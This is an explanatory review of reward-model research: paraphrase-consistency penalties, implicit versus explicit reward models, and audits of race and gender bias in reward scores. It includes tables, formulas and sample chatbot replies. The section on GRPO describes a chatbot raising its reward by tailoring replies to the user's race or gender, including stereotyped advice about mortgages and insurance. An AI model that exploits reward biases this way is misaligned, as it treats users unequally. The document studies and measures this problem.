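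To make reward models steadier, Wu and colleagues trained one on replies with human ratings and added a penalty for scoring a reply and its paraphrase differently. For a prompt x, a reply y with rating s, and a paraphrase y′, training minimises the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

The first term measures how far the reply's score is from its rating, and the second measures how far apart the scores for the two wordings are. The weight on the second term, α, was 10 in the main experiments. Suppose a reply has a rating of 3.0, and the model scores it 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.7. The first term is then 0.2² = 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.5² = 2.5, so training mostly pulls the two scores together.

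Both scores in the penalty are for replies to the same prompt, so any offset the prompt adds to both scores cancels. The method treats two wordings as equivalent only within the same context, which is where Grice's theory best supports doing so. The researchers also tried paraphrasing prompts, but this worked less well in early tests.

The table compares a standard reward model with one trained using the penalty. In each cell, the standard model comes first.

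| RewardBench items | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, altered wording (all kinds) | Points lost on paraphrases alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 90.5% | 78.3% / 82.6% | 5.0 / 1.4 |
| Harder chat | 70.6% / 66.4% | 54.1% / 57.7% | 6.6 / 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6% / 78.9% | 75.3% / 73.1% | 11.8 / 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 84.9% | 65.9% / 69.1% | 4.9 / 5.5 |

The penalty roughly halved the overall drop in accuracy from altered wording in both kinds of chat, even though the model had trained only on paraphrases, not typos or stray symbols. It also lowered accuracy on the original wording in all four groups. Harder chat is the most relevant group here because its items depend on subtle differences between replies. In that group, the drop on paraphrases barely changed, and because the penalised model started from a lower accuracy, it got only about 60% of the paraphrased items right,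 compared with 64% for the standard model. The penalised model may have learned to overlook small differences in wording that mattered.

The penalised model was still the more useful of the two for improving a chatbot. Wu and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 64 replies to each prompt, and in one experiment they trained a chatbot on those replies. An AI judge preferred the results from the penalised model in up to 59% of comparisons.

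### Paraphrases written without the prompt

The penalty assumes that the paraphrases mean the same as the originals. A language model wrote them under instructions to keep the meaning exactly the same, but it was given only the text to reword, not the prompt that the reply was answering. Without the prompt, the model could preserve what a reply stated but had to guess what it implied.

The guess will often be right, because most implicatures survive rewording. Exceptions include changing "half full" to "half empty" and replacing the laborious phrase in Grice's review with "sang". Reversing the order of two clauses can also change what they imply. "She took the tablet and felt sick" suggests that the tablet made her sick, while "She felt sick and took the tablet" suggests that she took it as a remedy.

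Changing "Dolphin and shark" to "Shark and dolphin" is harmless if the user asked for any two sea animals, but it makes a right answer wrong if the user asked for the more intelligent animal first. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no strict guarantee of equivalence and relied on small-scale manual checks. They describe no separate check of what the replies implied.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reword 400 replies with as little overlap as possible, then read 40 of the results and judged 39 valid. The other failed because its prompt required one particular answer, such as the name of a specific country, that couldn't be reworded. An automatic check by GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of the 400 paraphrases, but it compared each paraphrase with the original without seeing the prompt, so it could easily miss failures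 of this kind. One failure in 40 is a low rate, though a sample that small is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%.

Their main subject was how two kinds of reward model cope with new wording. An explicit reward model is the ordinary kind, with a layer that outputs a score. An implicit reward model takes its score from a chatbot's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π₀ is the chatbot before training, π is the chatbot after it, and β is a fixed scaling factor. A reply gets a high score if training has made the chatbot more likely to write it. Direct preference optimization produces a reward model of this kind.

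In a small experiment by Razin and colleagues, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred replies in the training data agreed ("A truthful reply is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: never"). Both explicit and implicit reward models learned to rank these replies perfectly. When tested on new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly. The implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, which means they almost always preferred the reply that disagreed.

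Razin and colleagues explain this by calculating how one training step on a pair of replies changes the score of a third. In an explicit model, the change depends on whether the network represents the third reply more like the preferred reply or the rejected one, and these representations largely reflect meaning. In an implicit model, it also depends on the exact words. Making "yes" more probable makes other words that could take its place, such as "certainly", less probable. Training on a preferred reply can therefore lower the score of its paraphrase.

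The contrast was much weaker with realistic conversations. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit models' average accuracy from 75.2% to 68.7% and the implicit models' from 64.6% to 57.9%, so both lost between six and seven points. The implicit models were already less accurate on the original replies, and Razin and colleagues attribute this to the test replies using different words from the training replies.

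Some of the new wordings in the small experiment were also weaker than the originals. For example, "I lean toward not really" is more hesitant than "My judgement: never". This did no harm in that experiment, because the models only had to rank agreement above disagreement. It would matter under Wu and colleagues' penalty, which would require the reward model to give a firm refusal and a hesitant one the same score.

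### The same reply for two different users

A developer may also want a reward model to ignore a difference between users. When the difference is irrelevant to the request, the chatbot should give both users the same help. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a person as Black or white, or as female or male.

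The researchers first audited Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the small reward model that did best on pairs in RMGAP. A chatbot wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and the reward model scored each reply under both prompts of the pair. The researchers kept only replies without race or gender words that would need changing for the other user, so both scores were for identical text. On average, the same reply scored about 0.24 points higher when the prompt named a white person rather than a Black person, and about 0.24 points higher when it named a man rather than a woman. The prompt naming a white person produced the higher score in 69% of race comparisons, and the prompt naming a man did so in 74% of gender comparisons.

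The size of the difference depended on which prompt the chatbot had been answering when it wrote the reply.

| Pair | Advantage of the white or male prompt, for replies written to it | The same advantage, for replies written to the Black or female prompt | Constant shift | Own-prompt bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 0.331 | 0.153 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Male and female | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

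Demir and colleagues split these figures into two parts. The constant shift, which is the average of the two advantages, favours white or male prompts whatever the reply. The own-prompt bonus, which is half the difference between them, favours a reply under the prompt the chatbot wrote it for. For race, the shift is 0.24 and the bonus is 0.09, so a reply written for the white prompt gains 0.33 (0.24 + 0.09) under that prompt, while one written for the Black prompt gains 0.15 (0.24 − 0.09) when it moves to the white prompt.

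The constant shift is a prompt offset, so it has no effect on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method in this study. GRPO subtracts the average score of all 16 replies to a prompt from each reply's score, which removes the shift, and then divides by the standard deviation of the scores. But if a developer pooled replies to many prompts and kept the highest-scoring ones, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did, the shift would lead them to keep slightly too many replies written for white or male users.

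Offsets cannot explain the bonus. The difference between the two advantages is 0.178 for race and 0.291 for gender. This is the same kind of quantity as the 3.5-point result in the ibuprofen calculation, though far smaller. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these differences would shift an even choice to about 54% for race and 57% for gender.

GRPO would also remove a bonus that all 16 replies to a prompt earned equally. The bonus affects training because some replies fit the described user more closely than others, and the reward model apparently gives those replies higher scores. The chatbot can then raise its reward by writing differently for each group of users, even when the request gives no reason to.

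### Labels and word swaps

Demir and colleagues did not want the chatbot to ignore race and gender in every case. They sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts into three classes:

- 1,737 invariant pairs, where both users should get the same help, such as cooking instructions;
- 379 dependent pairs, where a correct answer has to differ, such as a list of notable female or male filmmakers;
- 466 agnostic pairs, where either approach is reasonable, such as advice before a blind date.

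OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels using a written policy that the researchers developed with domain experts. Under the policy, a pair is dependent if one version of the question is factually impossible, if the answers must list different people, if the attribute changes a health or risk assessment, or if the request concerns a resource that differs between the groups. The model had to name the specific content that would differ before calling a pair dependent. Positively framed requests were labelled invariant by default.

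The researchers also needed a rule for when two replies count as the same. A reply to a woman may say "she" where the reply to a man says "he", so they wrote a program that swaps only such words. It turns "The female patient should schedule a follow-up. She can call her doctor tomorrow" into the same advice about a male patient. Other rules determine whether "her" becomes "his" or "him", and leave quotations and phrases such as "Black Friday" unchanged. The program doesn't change names, and it swaps gendered words even when they refer to someone other than the user. In one of the researchers' examples, a man's advice to his son becomes a woman's advice to her daughter.

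The swap keeps the stated content parallel but can change what is implied. Suppose a chatbot tells a job applicant, "As a woman, you should think about whether you can handle the travel," and the swapped version replaces "woman" with "man." Many readers would take the original as a hint about childcare or frailty, but few would read the swapped version that way.

### Four training objectives

The researchers compared ordinary GRPO with four ways of treating the two prompts in an invariant pair alike. Here, x and x′ are the prompts, y and y′ are replies to them, and τ is the word swap.

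Response matching penalises the chatbot for giving different next-word probabilities under the two prompts. This comes close to treating replies as equivalent only if their wording is identical, so it also penalises harmless differences such as "he" versus "she".

Reward symmetrization scores each reply under both prompts and trains on the average,

½[r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))].

Averaging scores across the two users reduces the advantage of a reply that scores well only for the user it addresses. But the average doesn't reflect the gap between the two scores. A reply that scores 10 for one user and 2 for the other averages 6, which beats a reply that scores 5 for both.

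Reward expectation matching allows the wording to differ if the replies are equally good on average. With μ and μ′ as the average scores of the replies to x and x′, it adds the penalty

½(μ − μ′)².

Prompt offsets distort this comparison. The audit suggests that if the chatbot gave identical replies to a white user and a Black user, the replies' average scores would still differ by about 0.24. The penalty would then push the chatbot towards worse replies for the white user and better ones for the Black user, to close a gap that came from the reward model alone.

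Transformed reward expectation matching avoids this by comparing both sets of replies under one prompt at a time. With E for the average, its penalty is

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

Offsets cancel within each bracket. If the two users get identical replies that contain no words to swap, both brackets are zero.

Even this version equates only average scores. An encouraging reply to a man and a cautious one to a woman could earn the same score, and training would then treat them as equivalent even though they convey different things about each person's chances.

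### What the training changed

Demir and colleagues first trained a small chatbot only on conversations that mention no people. It treated the groups alike but wasn't very helpful. They then trained it for 1,000 steps on invariant pairs and tested it on pairs it hadn't seen.

Ordinary GRPO made the chatbot more helpful but less even-handed. The resulting chatbot had the largest difference between groups in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment. Three AI judges also gave its written replies the lowest scores on all four criteria: giving the same advice across groups, assuming the same ability, using the same tone and avoiding uninvited remarks about race or gender. All four alternatives did better on these criteria, with the transformed version doing best, and reached a similar reward on prompts that mention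 no people.

In the sample replies, the chatbot trained with ordinary GRPO said that choosing a health insurance plan for a Black grandmother called for "culturally competent" support, but said nothing similar for a white grandmother. After reward symmetrization, the chatbot told a woman that women often prefer fixed-rate mortgages, but only explained the two mortgage types to a man who asked the same question. Response matching did well on yes-or-no decisions but much worse in free writing, where the two replies began alike and then diverged.

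None of the methods restored the original chatbot's even-handedness. Even after transformed matching, the reward model scored replies written for a group 0.41 to 0.97 points higher than the swapped replies to its counterpart. This gap had been close to zero at the start.

The judges' scores are a rough measure. All three gave the same rating 81% of the time on invariant pairs, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.26, partly because most ratings were near the maximum. Each judge saw one reply and had to imagine how it would read with the attribute swapped, so no judge directly compared what the two users would learn from their replies.

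The researchers also trained chatbots on a mixture of prompts and applied the new objectives only to the invariant pairs. When a correct answer had to differ between the groups, the judges' scores fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed near their starting level under the two objectives tested, reward symmetrization and transformed matching. On multiple-choice questions that require different treatment, however, the chatbot trained with transformed matching was less accurate than the one trained with ordinary GRPO, so it may have applied some of what it learned from the invariant pairs to cases where the difference matters.

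### Who decides when context matters

Every result in that study depends on the labels. If the labelling model wrongly labels a pair invariant, training teaches the chatbot to ignore context it should use. This is a particular risk in medicine, where the model labelled 881 of 1,144 pairs from a health dataset invariant. Demir and colleagues accept that the labels involve contestable judgments about when context should change a reply, so they plan to release the prompt pairs but not their scoring guidelines.

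A written policy has advantages over leaving the decision to each judge's intuition, because other people can read it, object to a rule and relabel the data. This policy would also handle the ibuprofen case correctly if the researchers extended it from race and gender to kidney disease, because weak kidneys change a health assessment.

But all four grounds for calling a pair dependent concern what a correct answer must contain, so they don't cover cases where the same correct answer conveys different things to different users. In one of the study's invariant pairs, a white user and a Black user each ask how to reach a long-term savings goal. Suppose the chatbot tells both, "Your race won't hold you back." The white user may find the remark odd. The Black user may take it as a denial that discrimination exists, or as a sign that the chatbot expected race to be a problem.

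The judges' criteria would partly cover this example, because it contains an uninvited remark about race. They would apply less easily to a sentence that mentions no group, such as "You'll need to be more assertive when you ask for a raise." A woman who has often heard that women are too timid might read a stereotype into it, while a man might take it as ordinary advice. A policy that labels prompts before anyone has written a reply can't account for every such sentence.

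The prompts have implicatures too. One invariant pair is about which Disneyland rides a ten-year-old would enjoy, with the child described as male in one prompt and female in the other. By Grice's maxim of Relation, a parent who mentions the child's sex seems to think it matters to the answer. Another pair is about the role of "the male change management executive" or the female one, and few people would use that phrase unless they were asking about gender. When the source prompt mentioned no race or gender, a language model had added the description. A chatbot that discusses gender in its answer may be responding to what the prompt implies, but the judges would treat the discussion as uninvited. The policy gives gift recommendations as an example of an agnostic case, and it is hard to see why rides for a child should be different.

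In an earlier study, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put the identity in the reply instead of the prompt. They trained reward models on Reddit comments, then added statements such as "I am a woman." to the start of replies. On questions from a legal advice forum, one reward model preferred a reply beginning "I am a woman." to the same reply without the statement in 98.8% of cases, and to the same reply beginning "I am a man." in 90.5%. The statement could also outweigh the quality of the reply. With replies from a forum about workplace problems, the model chose the better reply only 47% of the time when the better one began "I am a man." and the worse one "I am a woman."

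Demir and colleagues' audit kept the reply string fixed and changed the context, whereas these statements change the string and add information about the speaker. Starting a comment about maternity leave with "I am a woman." suggests personal experience, so a reader could reasonably give that comment more weight. This can't justify a 98.8% preference across legal questions, most of which have nothing to do with the adviser's sex, but it means that replies with and without the statement are not always equivalent.

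The statement also conveys something different when a chatbot makes it, because a chatbot's claim to be a woman is false. Kumar and colleagues found that reward models trained on Anthropic's data, where machines wrote the replies, gave higher scores to replies with no identity statement. They suggest that such statements look unnatural in that data.

To fix this, they made three copies of each training comparison, added randomly chosen identity statements to the replies, and kept the original verdicts. This assumes that the statements never change which reply people prefer. The retraining greatly reduced the statements' effect on accuracy and only slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary replies. The retrained models treated "I am a woman." and "I am a man." almost equally but still clearly preferred replies with neither. That preference is right for a chatbot's replies, but in comments by people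 it might penalise a useful mention of experience.
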